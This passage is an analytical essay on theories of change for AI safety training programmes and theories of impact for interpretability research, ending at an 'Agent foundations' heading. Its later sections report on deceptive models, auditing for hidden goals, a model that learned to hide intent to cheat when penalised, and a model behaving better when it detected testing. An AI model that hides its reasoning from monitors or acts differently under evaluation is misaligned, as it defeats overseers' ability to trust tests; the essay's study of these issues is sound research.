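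For a theory of change, the charity has to defend each arrow.

| Step | Why it should follow | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing applicants → capable fellows | Applications and tests reveal promise | Scores predict research ability |
| Supervised research → skills and papers | Experienced researchers correct mistakes early | Mentors turn up, and fellows wouldn't learn as fast without them |
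| Skills and papers → jobs in AI safety | Employers can see what the fellows can do | The fellows would not have got such jobs anyway |
| Jobs → more or better safety work | More people are doing the work | Employers would otherwise have left the jobs empty or hired somebody worse |
| Safety work → lower risk | Developers and governments use the results | The work is useful, and does more to make AI safe than to make it powerful |

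The logic model shows a single arrow from papers to jobs and leaves out these assumptions. The 30 fellows were chosen from 600 applicants, so they are able and keen, and many would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 12 of the 18 fellows working on AI safety would have been doing so by then without the fellowship. The fellowship then brought in only the other six. If employers would have found somebody equally good for four of those six jobs, the field has gained two people, at $900,000 each.

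That is too harsh in some ways. The four people who missed out on the jobs may have done other safety work instead, in which case the field did grow. The 12 who would have joined the field anyway may also have joined sooner. If each started six months earlier, that adds six person-years, or two if employers would have filled two-thirds of those jobs just as well. With the lower figure and two new researchers who each stay for five years, the fellowship has bought 12 extra person-years of work for $150,000 each, which a funder might think a good price. The answer depends on how many people would have come anyway, how much sooner they came, and how many jobs would have gone to someone as good, but the charity's logic model includes none of these numbers.

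Mentors' time is also easy to overlook, because the inputs list only the number of mentors. If each of the 15 gives five hours a week, the fellowship uses 750 hours of senior researchers' time, or nearly 19 full working weeks. That time may be worth more than the money if the field is short of senior researchers.

### Whether to write the theory down

In 2020 Michael Aird, who had recently worked at Convergence Analysis, asked whether research organisations make theory of change diagrams, whether they publish them, and whether they should. He thought the diagrams might be quite useful, but he had seen only two from research organisations: one from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, and one from Convergence Analysis, which he had helped to draw. Convergence left out the arrows from each activity to the outcomes it helped to bring about, partly because so many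 arrows would have cluttered the page. The omission is understandable, but without those arrows the diagram is a logic model rather than a theory of change.

One person who replied to Aird had argued for more explicit strategy at several research organisations, and had disagreed with their leaders so strongly that it affected the person's decisions about which jobs to take. The person had since moved towards the leaders' view because the leaders had more experience. Some of those leaders believed they had already thought about strategy in their ordinary work and that a formal exercise wouldn't be worth the time.

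Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a more careful defence of leaving a theory of change unstated. At Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he had started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers time to work out what to study. He began with a theory of change in his head and a conviction that there was something valuable to do in the area, and expected to find out what it was by trying. He agreed that an explicit theory helps colleagues to coordinate and makes mistakes easier to spot. But he argued that even a person's best written version may be cruder than their actual reasoning, and that following it could lead to worse decisions. If they keep following their private judgement instead, the published theory misleads its readers. Cotton-Barratt admitted that these drawbacks weighed on him and that he might be too reluctant to write things down. He also expected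 a shared, explicit theory to make more sense as the programme matured.

His argument is strongest for a new programme whose founders don't yet know which of several possible benefits it will actually have. It is weaker once somebody else is paying, because a funder can't evaluate a theory that isn't written down. Founders can also revise an unwritten theory without noticing, and come to treat whatever the programme achieved as its original goal. A fair compromise would be to publish a rough theory and say which parts are guesses.

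### What training programmes publish

AI safety has many training programmes, and their staff have collected a lot of figures. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to the field, reviews what 17 of them publish, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group of any kind, whether matched, randomised or made up of rejected applicants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters estimates spending on such programmes at $70 million or more.

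The audit covers only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without releasing them. So funders may know more than outsiders, who can't check the funders' methods. ML4Good, which runs short training camps and wasn't in the audit, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had used to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group.

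MATS has published more data on its outcomes than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90 per cent, if they had all stayed. In a more recent recruitment message, MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security.

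In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to use because it combines two very different answers. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Thirty per cent would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined seem likely to have looked for another route into the field. When MATS asked scholars on its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 24 per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 21 per cent a job at a technology company that didn't work on alignment, and 13 per cent independent alignment research with a mentor.

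Kidd replies that MATS mainly tries to speed people up. It picks the strongest applicants it can find, and they would presumably turn it down if they had a better option, such as a job at a leading safety organisation. This is good evidence that MATS was the best option its fellows had that season, but little evidence of where they would have been a year or two later without the programme.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's data, it is evidence about the upper bound of the programme's effect, since alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer. The analysis has inconsistencies. Its summary reports that alumni credit connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but skills come first in its count, with 32 mentions against 30 for the CV and 24 for professional connections. It also lists 94 per cent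 of one group of 18 alumni at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent of the same group at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so either the categories overlap heavily or somebody miscoded them. I would not base a funding decision on any single figure in it.

BlueDot Impact claims on its website that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the figure. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, so it should be able to afford a proper follow-up of its graduates.

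An earlier analysis of the alignment course that the same team ran in 2022 was far more informative. The staff admitted 342 people, at a cost of £440 each, and judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. Early in 2024 they looked up each person online and sent out a survey, and found 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. They reread the applications and found that 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work on AI safety, while 20 had not expressed any interest. They concluded that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course, and that it had helped the 85 get there sooner or do better.

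This is an attempt to separate the course's effect from what would have happened without it. It raises the cost from about £1,400 for each of the 105 people to about £7,500 for each of the 20, and the true cost may be higher still. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and public interest in AI rose steeply while these people were deciding what to do, so some who hadn't mentioned AI safety in their applications might have turned to it anyway. Without a comparison group that didn't take the course, nobody can say how many.

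AI Safety Camp has run since 2018 and spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. It is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have made a big step may not have needed the camp to do so. Thomas-Walters noticed that the better-funded programmes tended to disclose less. Kidd's explanation was that AI Safety Camp needed an independent report more because it had struggled to raise money. If he is right, funders could get better evidence by asking for it.

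*Where do AI Safety Fellows go* reports that 80 per cent of more than 600 alumni of various fellowships now work in AI safety, about the same as MATS's rate. The figure came from a quick exercise that relied on AI tools and personal judgement. Even if it is roughly right, these data, like MATS's, can't show whether most fellowships teach about equally well or most select people who were already heading into the field.

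### Finding a comparison group

All 17 programmes turn away most of their applicants, and Thomas-Walters suggests tracking those who nearly got in. In a regression discontinuity design, the evaluator compares people just above an admission cut-off with people just below it. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more. An applicant with 71 is hardly different from one with 69, so if 75 per cent of those just above the line later work on AI safety and 60 per cent of those just below it do, the programme probably accounts for most of the difference. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) used this design to study a Dutch early-career research grant, and found that people who narrowly won it received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as people who narrowly missed it.

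Most of the outcomes are on public professional profiles, so the evaluator could compare the two groups without a survey. Programmes would need consent, or a documented legal reason, to use applicants' scores this way.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 programme, according to an analysis of selection at MATS (2026) from the same unsigned source. Automated scoring cut them to about 600, then each mentor's team ranked its own applicants and MATS made about 120 offers. The only sharp cut-off is therefore at the 600 mark, but hardly anybody on either side of it ends up with a place, so comparing the two sides would reveal almost nothing about the programme's effect. The 63 or so people on the waiting list are a better comparison group.

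MATS could estimate its effect by comparing its fellows with the people on its waiting list. Suppose 80 per cent of the 120 fellows and 60 per cent of the 63 people on the waiting list are working on AI safety eighteen months later. The gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, which would be good evidence of an effect. If the figure for the waiting list were 70 per cent, the gap would be only 10 points and the margin about 13, so a single cohort wouldn't be enough to show an effect. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and could combine them, but smaller fellowships would have to pool their data with others. The comparison would slightly overstate MATS's effect, because mentors preferred the people who got in. The waiting list should still contain plenty of people as good as those admitted, though, because application data explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the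 variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

Someone from ML4Good raised a more serious objection. In a camp of 15, the three best participants may matter more than the other 12 combined, and nobody comparable to those three gets turned away. A study of borderline applicants would miss the people the camp mainly exists for. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to borderline applicants. Neither has data on this. A funder could use the near-miss study to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it would be weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist.

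A lottery among the best applicants would give clearer results, and one commenter from global health urged MATS to try it for a single round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that good mentors are rarer than good fellows, and that the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, too little time to use a cohort for an experiment whose results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to people on past waiting lists, which would take nothing from mentors or fellows.

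### The links after the job

Even a perfect comparison group would test only whether training leads to employment. The next assumption is that the job would otherwise have gone unfilled or to somebody worse, and only employers can say whether that is true. Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. The only evidence close to this that Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity outside the audit, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

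The assumption may not hold for junior researchers. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the shortages in the field, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while BlueDot puts the number working to make AI go well at only a few thousand. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* likewise argues that most programmes select and train researchers, although people are scarcer in other roles. MATS has interviewed employers about what they need, but describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Data on how long vacancies stay open, or how many good applicants each one attracts, would be more useful, and organisations could collect it from records they already keep.

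No training programme has measured the last step in its logic model, from safety work to lower risk. BlueDot Impact writes in *Startup studio* that it believes the field must grow from about 2,000 full-time people to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. On that view, each new person counts as progress, but a head count can't show whether their work is useful. Kidd warned that other near-term proxies for lower risk may also mislead. For example, researchers still disagree about whether training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers has made the world safer or mostly made the systems easier to sell.

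The 2024 MATS survey asked alumni about their career plans and theory of change, and told them to spend no more than five minutes answering. One planned to work out how to break neural networks down into parts, so that the study of what happens inside AI systems could properly begin. That would allow proper work to begin on the theory of how agents reason, which would in turn allow proper research on alignment to begin.

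## Theory of impact: why one line of research should reduce risk

The alumnus who hoped to break neural networks down into parts assumed that this kind of research, whoever did it, would eventually make AI safer. A theory of impact is the argument for such an assumption. Researchers can usually describe in detail their results and the catastrophe they want to prevent, so the gaps in the argument tend to be between the two, where somebody has to act differently because of the research.

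### Dafoe's two models

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe describes an asset-decision model with two stages between research and reduced risk. Research first produces assets, which later help somebody, such as an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. Assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared understanding of the risks, and advisers whom powerful people trust.

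Dafoe compares putting AI under international control with the attempt to do the same for nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have known in 1913, such as Soviet espionage, the details of bomb-making, and the personalities of the people involved. The most serious American plan relied on the technical brilliance of advisers such as Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, is almost bound to fail, but that experts who had tried to write one would be better prepared when the negotiations came.

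Dafoe therefore rejects what he calls the product model, which values research mainly for its written answers to specific questions. That model suits work such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what the product should do. For AI governance, he guesses that about 80 per cent of the value comes from making researchers more competent and credible, expanding the network of experts, and giving junior people training and jobs. He calls this view the field-building model. For technical AI safety, he attributes more of the value to written results, but still less than half.

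Dafoe's asset-decision model leaves open which decision the research will affect and whether the decision-maker will use it. Suppose a researcher writes a report on how inspectors could count AI chips. Treaty negotiators may never read it, or their governments may overrule them. Or the negotiators may adopt every recommendation and then find that a rival's engineers have learned to manage with fewer chips. A theory of impact for the report has to explain why these outcomes are unlikely, which the model does not do on its own.

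The field-building model leaves open what the larger field will do. Somebody who learns AI policy on a grant can later work for a regulator, or for a company that lobbies against regulation. The model also makes it hard to choose between projects. If 80 per cent of the value does not come from the written product, a funder could pay for a useless report and still get most of the benefit, although such a report would presumably do little for its author's credibility. Dafoe partly avoids this problem by advising researchers to aim for good products anyway, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses it produces. He also expects the product model to fit better as particular problems become urgent, so his 80 per cent is probably too high now that governments are writing laws on AI.

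### Nanda's list for interpretability

Interpretability is research into the internal workings of AI models. A language model's abilities come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell what these numbers do just by reading them. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features affect one another. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of parts like these.

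*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects the arguments that Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, had heard for how interpretability research would reduce existential risk. He counted 19, and the published list has a twentieth that he credits to Tao Lin. He wrote it in one to three hours and warned that many entries overlap. All but one fall into five groups, according to what people would do with the research.

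| What people would do | Theories on Nanda's list | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Check a model before relying on it | Auditing a finished model; auditing it for deception; auditing partway through training | The developer holds back or repairs a model that fails |
| Train models differently | Better human feedback; checks at each step when AI helps to supervise AI; interpretability tools in the training signal; stepping in when training goes wrong; getting models to reveal what they know | The tools keep working when developers train models against them |
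| Understand the danger better | Faster alignment research; predicting future systems; evidence for or against feared failures; forecasting sudden jumps in ability | Researchers change what they work on, and the new work succeeds |
| Influence other people | Trust between rival developers; industry norms; regulation; two changes in the culture of machine learning | Companies and governments act on what they learn |
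| Use AI in another way | Learning from a model's internals instead of deploying it; training AIs to interpret other AIs | The substitute is good enough for developers to choose it |

The entry left over asks whether anybody needs a theory of impact for understanding systems that nobody currently understands.

Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the theories out of ten. Faster alignment research came first, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general, which was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Regulation and trust between developers came last. He describes the ratings as off the cuff, so the order deserves little weight. Still, the top-rated theory is the least complete, because faster alignment research reduces risk only if the research it speeds up has a good theory of impact of its own.

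### From a finding to lower risk

Auditing for deception addresses the worry that a model could behave well in tests only because it has detected that it is being tested. For an audit to lower the risk, researchers first have to find an internal sign of deception that also appears in models nobody deliberately made deceptive. Their tool then has to catch most deceptive models without flagging too many honest ones. The developer has to believe the result, withhold the model, work out what went wrong, and train a safe one. It also has to be the case that nobody else releases a dangerous model in the meantime.

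Suppose one model in 20 is deceptive, and the tool catches 80 per cent of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag 40 of the 50 deceptive ones and about 48 honest ones. A model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being deceptive, down from 5 per cent, a useful reduction. But a flagged model is slightly more likely to be honest than deceptive, so a developer with a launch date has an easy excuse to release it anyway.

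Repairing the model is also difficult. Charlie Steiner, whom Charbel-Raphaël Segerie quotes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), points out that retraining a model with the same method tends to produce the same fault. If a training method always produces deceptive models and the tool catches four in five, a developer who keeps retraining will need five attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model will be deceptive.

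Segerie also quotes an argument about competitors from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. If the audit finds that a model is safe, the model would have been safe anyway. If the audit finds that it is dangerous, the developer holds it back and a less careful company causes the disaster instead. This argument assumes that the less careful company is close behind and doesn't audit its own models. An audit could still help if the developer had a long lead, every major developer used the tool, or the result persuaded the others to stop.

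Persuading others is a separate route on Nanda's list. On this route, researchers find a model that seems to share its makers' goals but internally pursues different ones, and they show it to people outside their team. Those people conclude that the danger is general and not a defect in one model, so developers and governments agree to slow down, and researchers use the time to learn how to make safe models. The first step needs only one convincing example, which is far easier to get than proof that a model has no hidden goals.

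The later steps depend on whether people who can't read the technical evidence will believe it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thinks interpretability researchers need to explain better why an alarm from a deception detector matters. Segerie doubts that interpretability researchers are the best people to provide the evidence. He notes that AI systems already bluff at poker, and thinks that a public statement on AI risk did more for cooperation than interpretability probably ever will. The poker example is weak, because poker programs are meant to bluff their opponents, and nobody would slow AI development over that. His point about the public statement is stronger, since the experts who signed it needed no new science.

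The discussion group disagreed most about whether to save interpretability tools for audits or to use them in training. Nanda preferred audits because training normally gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even a very sophisticated deceiver might not know how to hide those thoughts. Using the tool in training would give the model that feedback, and training may then favour models that fool the tool.

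Others in the group thought that a model might learn to deceive without having deceptive thoughts at the time, by following habits it had formed earlier. They also thought that using the tool early in training could stop a crude deceiver before it became a sophisticated one. Some evidence from models' written reasoning supports Nanda's view. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks learned to cheat without writing it down. Researchers can test on small models whether the same happens with internal activity.

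### What a theory of impact has to contain

*Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise from a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, gives three questions for testing any theory of this kind: how much a person would have to understand about the model, how complete that understanding would have to be, and whether the task requires looking inside the model at all.

The answers vary a good deal. Researchers would probably have to understand how a model works to find out whether it plans ahead. But they could find inputs that make it misbehave by having a program search its internals, without anybody understanding them. This is why the exercise refers to "model internals" rather than interpretability.

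How complete our understanding of a model must be depends on what we want to conclude. A crude method is useful if it finds one dangerous ability, but finding nothing is very little evidence that the model is safe. To conclude that, researchers need to have looked almost everywhere.

Researchers with a favourite method are most likely to skip the last test, which is whether it does better than the alternatives. Developers can already steer a model by rewording their instructions or training it further, so a method that steers it from the inside has to improve on these. The exercise suggests that internal methods might do so because they provide more information, which makes it harder for a model to hide something, and because they may reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. They may also fail in different circumstances from other methods, in which case it is worth using both.

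Auditing for deception does badly on the first two tests because it requires deep and nearly complete understanding, but it does well on the last because a deceptive model controls its outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, another story in the exercise, requires less understanding. Suppose a model usually picks an answer because it is trying to be honest, but once picks the answer it expects people to like. A detector could notice that the model had reached this answer in an unusual way and flag it for a person to check, even if nobody knew what either process was. The exercise encourages researchers to look for easier variants like this one.

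Dafoe's model covers who will act on the result, which none of the tests does, so a reasonable theory of impact would combine the model with the tests. It would name the result, explain how good it has to be and why other methods wouldn't be enough, and then identify who would use it and explain why their decisions would lower the risk. Interpretability as a whole is unlikely to have a single theory of impact. Before the workshop, several safety researchers each gave a different favourite, including auditing, editing models and testing which threats are real.

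### Segerie's critique and the replies

Segerie had taught interpretability and, by his own account, steered too many students towards it. His essay began as a reply to Nanda's list and became an argument that the field is overrated, although he still thinks some people should work on it.

Segerie's main premise is that people can probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it. People who look for bad behaviour in models do so by talking to them, and in 2023 interpretability had not helped anyone find the tricks that get chatbots to break their rules. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered a deceptive model, Segerie would expect it to have used ordinary prompting. This argument is convincing for ordinary faults but weaker for deception, because a deceptive model would try to give the right answers. Segerie responds that models of roughly human ability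 will have to write out their reasoning to plan anything complicated, and people can read it. He gives this hypothesis about a 60 per cent chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who proposed it, gives it 20 per cent.

Segerie also argues that detecting deception through internals is out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had set out eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached the second level. A deceptive model also may not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle until it finds itself in one.

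Segerie's third complaint is that nobody has described what finished interpretability would look like. One proposal is to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. But a feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that recognises danger, and a combination of harmless features can produce a harmful ability. Another is to work out the model's whole algorithm, but Segerie points to a well-known study of how GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, decides which of two names should end a sentence. The study explains the choice of one word, with many simplifications, and he says understanding the study fully takes a three-hour video.

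Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with much of this in a reply and added estimates. He thinks mechanistic interpretability has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would need to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, accounting for 90 per cent of what training achieved there. He estimates that an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. One of the field's best results, on how an image model detects curves, recovered about half of the model's performance on the usual measure of error. Greenblatt thinks this is probably well under 10 per cent of what training achieved, because each further improvement takes much more training than the last. He is more optimistic about methods that study a model's internals at a coarser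 level.

On predicting future systems, Segerie argues that interpretability has explained discoveries after other people made them. Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models acquire this ability suddenly during training, which Nanda's list gives as a hint of how new abilities might appear in future. But researchers could see the jump by testing the model's behaviour, and interpretability only showed what was happening inside the model at the time.

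Segerie then claims that interpretability could do harm, because it can give developers a false sense of control and its insights may help someone build a more powerful model. Shah replied that these objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, since any of them could make AI more useful and training could produce models that get around any of them. If the objections are decisive, they count against nearly all technical alignment work, including some of the research Segerie recommends. Shah suspected that Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI development and, if so, wished the essay's title had named alignment as its target, not only interpretability.

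The argument about where people work is harder to dismiss. Segerie reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, an AI safety training course, were on interpretability. An organiser replied that the projects were there to teach engineering skills. AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disagreed with most of the essay but accepted, based on Segerie's figures, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Even a sound theory of impact can be a poor reason for one more person to join a field, since the first ten researchers may do most of what can be done soon.

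Segerie's remaining point is that people would still be in danger if interpretability succeeded completely, just as nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though physicists understand exactly how they work. That is true, but it would only refute a theory of victory. A theory of impact only has to show that the research lowers the risk.

### Whether to choose basic science by backchaining

Ngo's main objection was to Segerie's method of judging new science by asking how a finding will prevent a catastrophe. This is the wrong test, he argued, because a breakthrough opens up uses that nobody could have imagined beforehand. His examples were somebody listing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and Galileo defending astronomy by its practical use. Ngo thinks interpretability is the best available way to understand how neural networks work, and that this is reason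 enough to recommend it. He sees Segerie's essay as typical of alignment researchers, who in his view are too keen to backchain from an end state and too slow to pursue whatever is giving them useful feedback now. He thinks most machine-learning researchers make the opposite mistake.

Galileo did defend astronomy by its practical use. He offered the Spanish crown, and later the Dutch, a way to find longitude at sea by timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Sailors couldn't keep a telescope steady enough on a moving deck, but surveyors later used the method to make much better maps. His theory of impact was wrong about who would use the discovery, but the discovery was still useful. This supports Ngo's view that scientists predict applications badly. It also shows that having an application in mind doesn't have to spoil the science.

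Segerie answered that Ngo's argument would recommend any piece of basic science equally, so people would still have to compare the difficulties and prospects of each. He has a point, since electricity and astronomy are famous because they proved useful, while investigations from the same period that led nowhere are rarely mentioned. The analogy also leaves out time. Galileo's successors had centuries to find uses for astronomy, whereas interpretability has to produce something useful before AI becomes too powerful to control. Safety researchers who expect powerful AI within ten years therefore need some reason to think that a use for their work will turn up by then.

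Shah's position lies between the two. He treats interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that alignment methods can later build on. For example, if researchers could tell what topics a model was considering, two AI systems in a debate could challenge each other's private thoughts as well as their statements. After an accident, researchers could find out whether the model had deceived people or had just not known something. He doesn't work backwards much from these uses when choosing his daily work, because he thinks nobody can predict what will be possible in several years. But he favours trying interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

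Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He said he went back and forth on how much to think about theories of impact day to day, compared with just trying to do good science, but he thought it better to have several in mind than to backchain carefully from one fragile theory. A single route fails if any step fails, so a researcher whose result could be useful to auditors, regulators and other alignment researchers has a better chance of reducing risk than one who depends on auditors alone. That advantage shrinks if all the routes share a step. Most of the routes on Nanda's list need tools that work on large, advanced models, so most would fail if nobody developed those tools.

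Some people doubt the value of understanding for a more basic reason, which the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts describes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. They see AI as engineering, a field that has always relied on concrete results, and think that at this stage it is more efficient to try things than to pause and look for theories. Potts finds some caution reasonable, but says that people who hold this view should hope others take the opposite one.

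Backchaining seems most useful for ruling projects out. If every way a proposed study could reduce risk depends on a tool that would take 20 years to build, and the researcher expects the danger in five, the study is a bad choice however interesting it is. For choosing among the remaining projects, results that can be checked on real models are probably a better guide than how good a project's theory of impact sounds.

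### What has changed since 2023

In his essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tries to provide the missing route. He lists the field's achievements, including the identification of 30 million features in one of the company's models, but writes that there was still a gap between the theory and its practical value. He wants a test like a medical scan that would examine a finished model for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and to seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to correct any problems with further training, and scan it again. This takes the audit route but risks the trouble with training against the tool, because a model that passes after several rounds may only have learned to hide its problems.

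The dates in the essay are also a problem. Amodei bet that interpretability would be able to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The scan might therefore come three to nine years after the AI it is meant to check. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also hoped that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up, but even two years would close only part of the gap. Without much faster progress, his theory of impact depends on a longer slowdown than he asks for.

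As evidence that the scan could work, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the exercise. Three of the four investigating teams identified the hidden goal, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Those three teams could study the model's training data as well as its internals, while the fourth could study neither, so the exercise can't show that studying the internals was essential. The researchers also knew there was a fault to find, because they had planted it.

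*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from at least a dozen institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ties the field to concrete scientific and engineering goals. It concludes that the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvement before many of the benefits can arrive. Sharkey and colleagues accept that the effects of basic science are hard to predict, but think specific goals help anyway. This is close to Nanda's later view and further from Ngo's.

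Nanda, by then leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, came to expect less from the most popular route. His essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains the completeness problem. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but to prove that there is none they would have to know that they hadn't missed it, and nobody can say whether understanding 90 per cent of a model would be enough, or 99.99. He was also impressed by how well methods that look only at a model's behaviour had worked. He now regards interpretability as one of several safeguards, each of which might catch what another misses.

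Part of the reason was the disappointing record of sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's tangled internal activity into cleaner features. They had been the field's biggest bet, but Nanda said in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that they had not lived up to early hopes. Probes often did better. These are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise something in a model's internal activity, such as a user's harmful intent. Nanda also said that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, as Segerie had claimed in 2023. Segerie has since become more optimistic about the field's prospects and accepts that some of his claims are out of date.

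In late 2025 Nanda announced that his team had changed its aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explains that the team had moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. It would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real problem. This shortens the theory of impact, since a team can see within months whether a method helps with the proxy. It also adds the assumption that success on the proxy will carry over to more dangerous models.

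The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people do pragmatic work of this kind. Under the heading "theory of change", it gives a one-sentence theory of impact in which researchers apply their skills to concrete problems and quickly develop tools for monitoring and controlling models, and these tools have a measurable effect on safety problems. The sentence doesn't mention the developer who has to adopt the tools.

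*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues for a similar standard across the field, with interpretability judged partly by what its explanations enable people to do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that this can combine the disadvantages of pursuing understanding and pursuing practical results. Researchers still do the hard work of studying internals, so they improve the chosen measure more slowly than somebody who would use any method. But because the measure determines which projects continue, they can't pursue understanding for its own sake either. The essay recommends scoring projects separately on what they teach us about how a model works and how much they improve its behaviour. That would suit a large organisation, which can fund a few projects that score only on the first. A small grant-maker may have to choose which of the two to fund.

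Interpretability research has changed at least one practice at a major AI developer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers report that their findings informed the use of probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. The probes help catch misuse, and the researchers tested theirs on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes need little extra computation because they reuse activity that the model already computes, and they work best alongside an ordinary classifier that reads the text. The theory of impact therefore holds up to the developer's decision to use the probes, though the method involves hardly any human understanding of the model. How much the probes reduce the risk of a catastrophe depends on how many serious attackers they stop and whether those attackers can turn to a model without them.

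Anthropic also used interpretability in its checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Researchers found internal patterns related to the model's awareness that it was in a test, and when they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. The audit route is meant to produce findings like this, because the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was. Outsiders can't tell how bad the finding would have had to be to stop the release. Audits can reduce risk without stopping a release, for instance by leading to better tests for the next model, but they would be much less useful if they could never stop one.

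### Agent foundations

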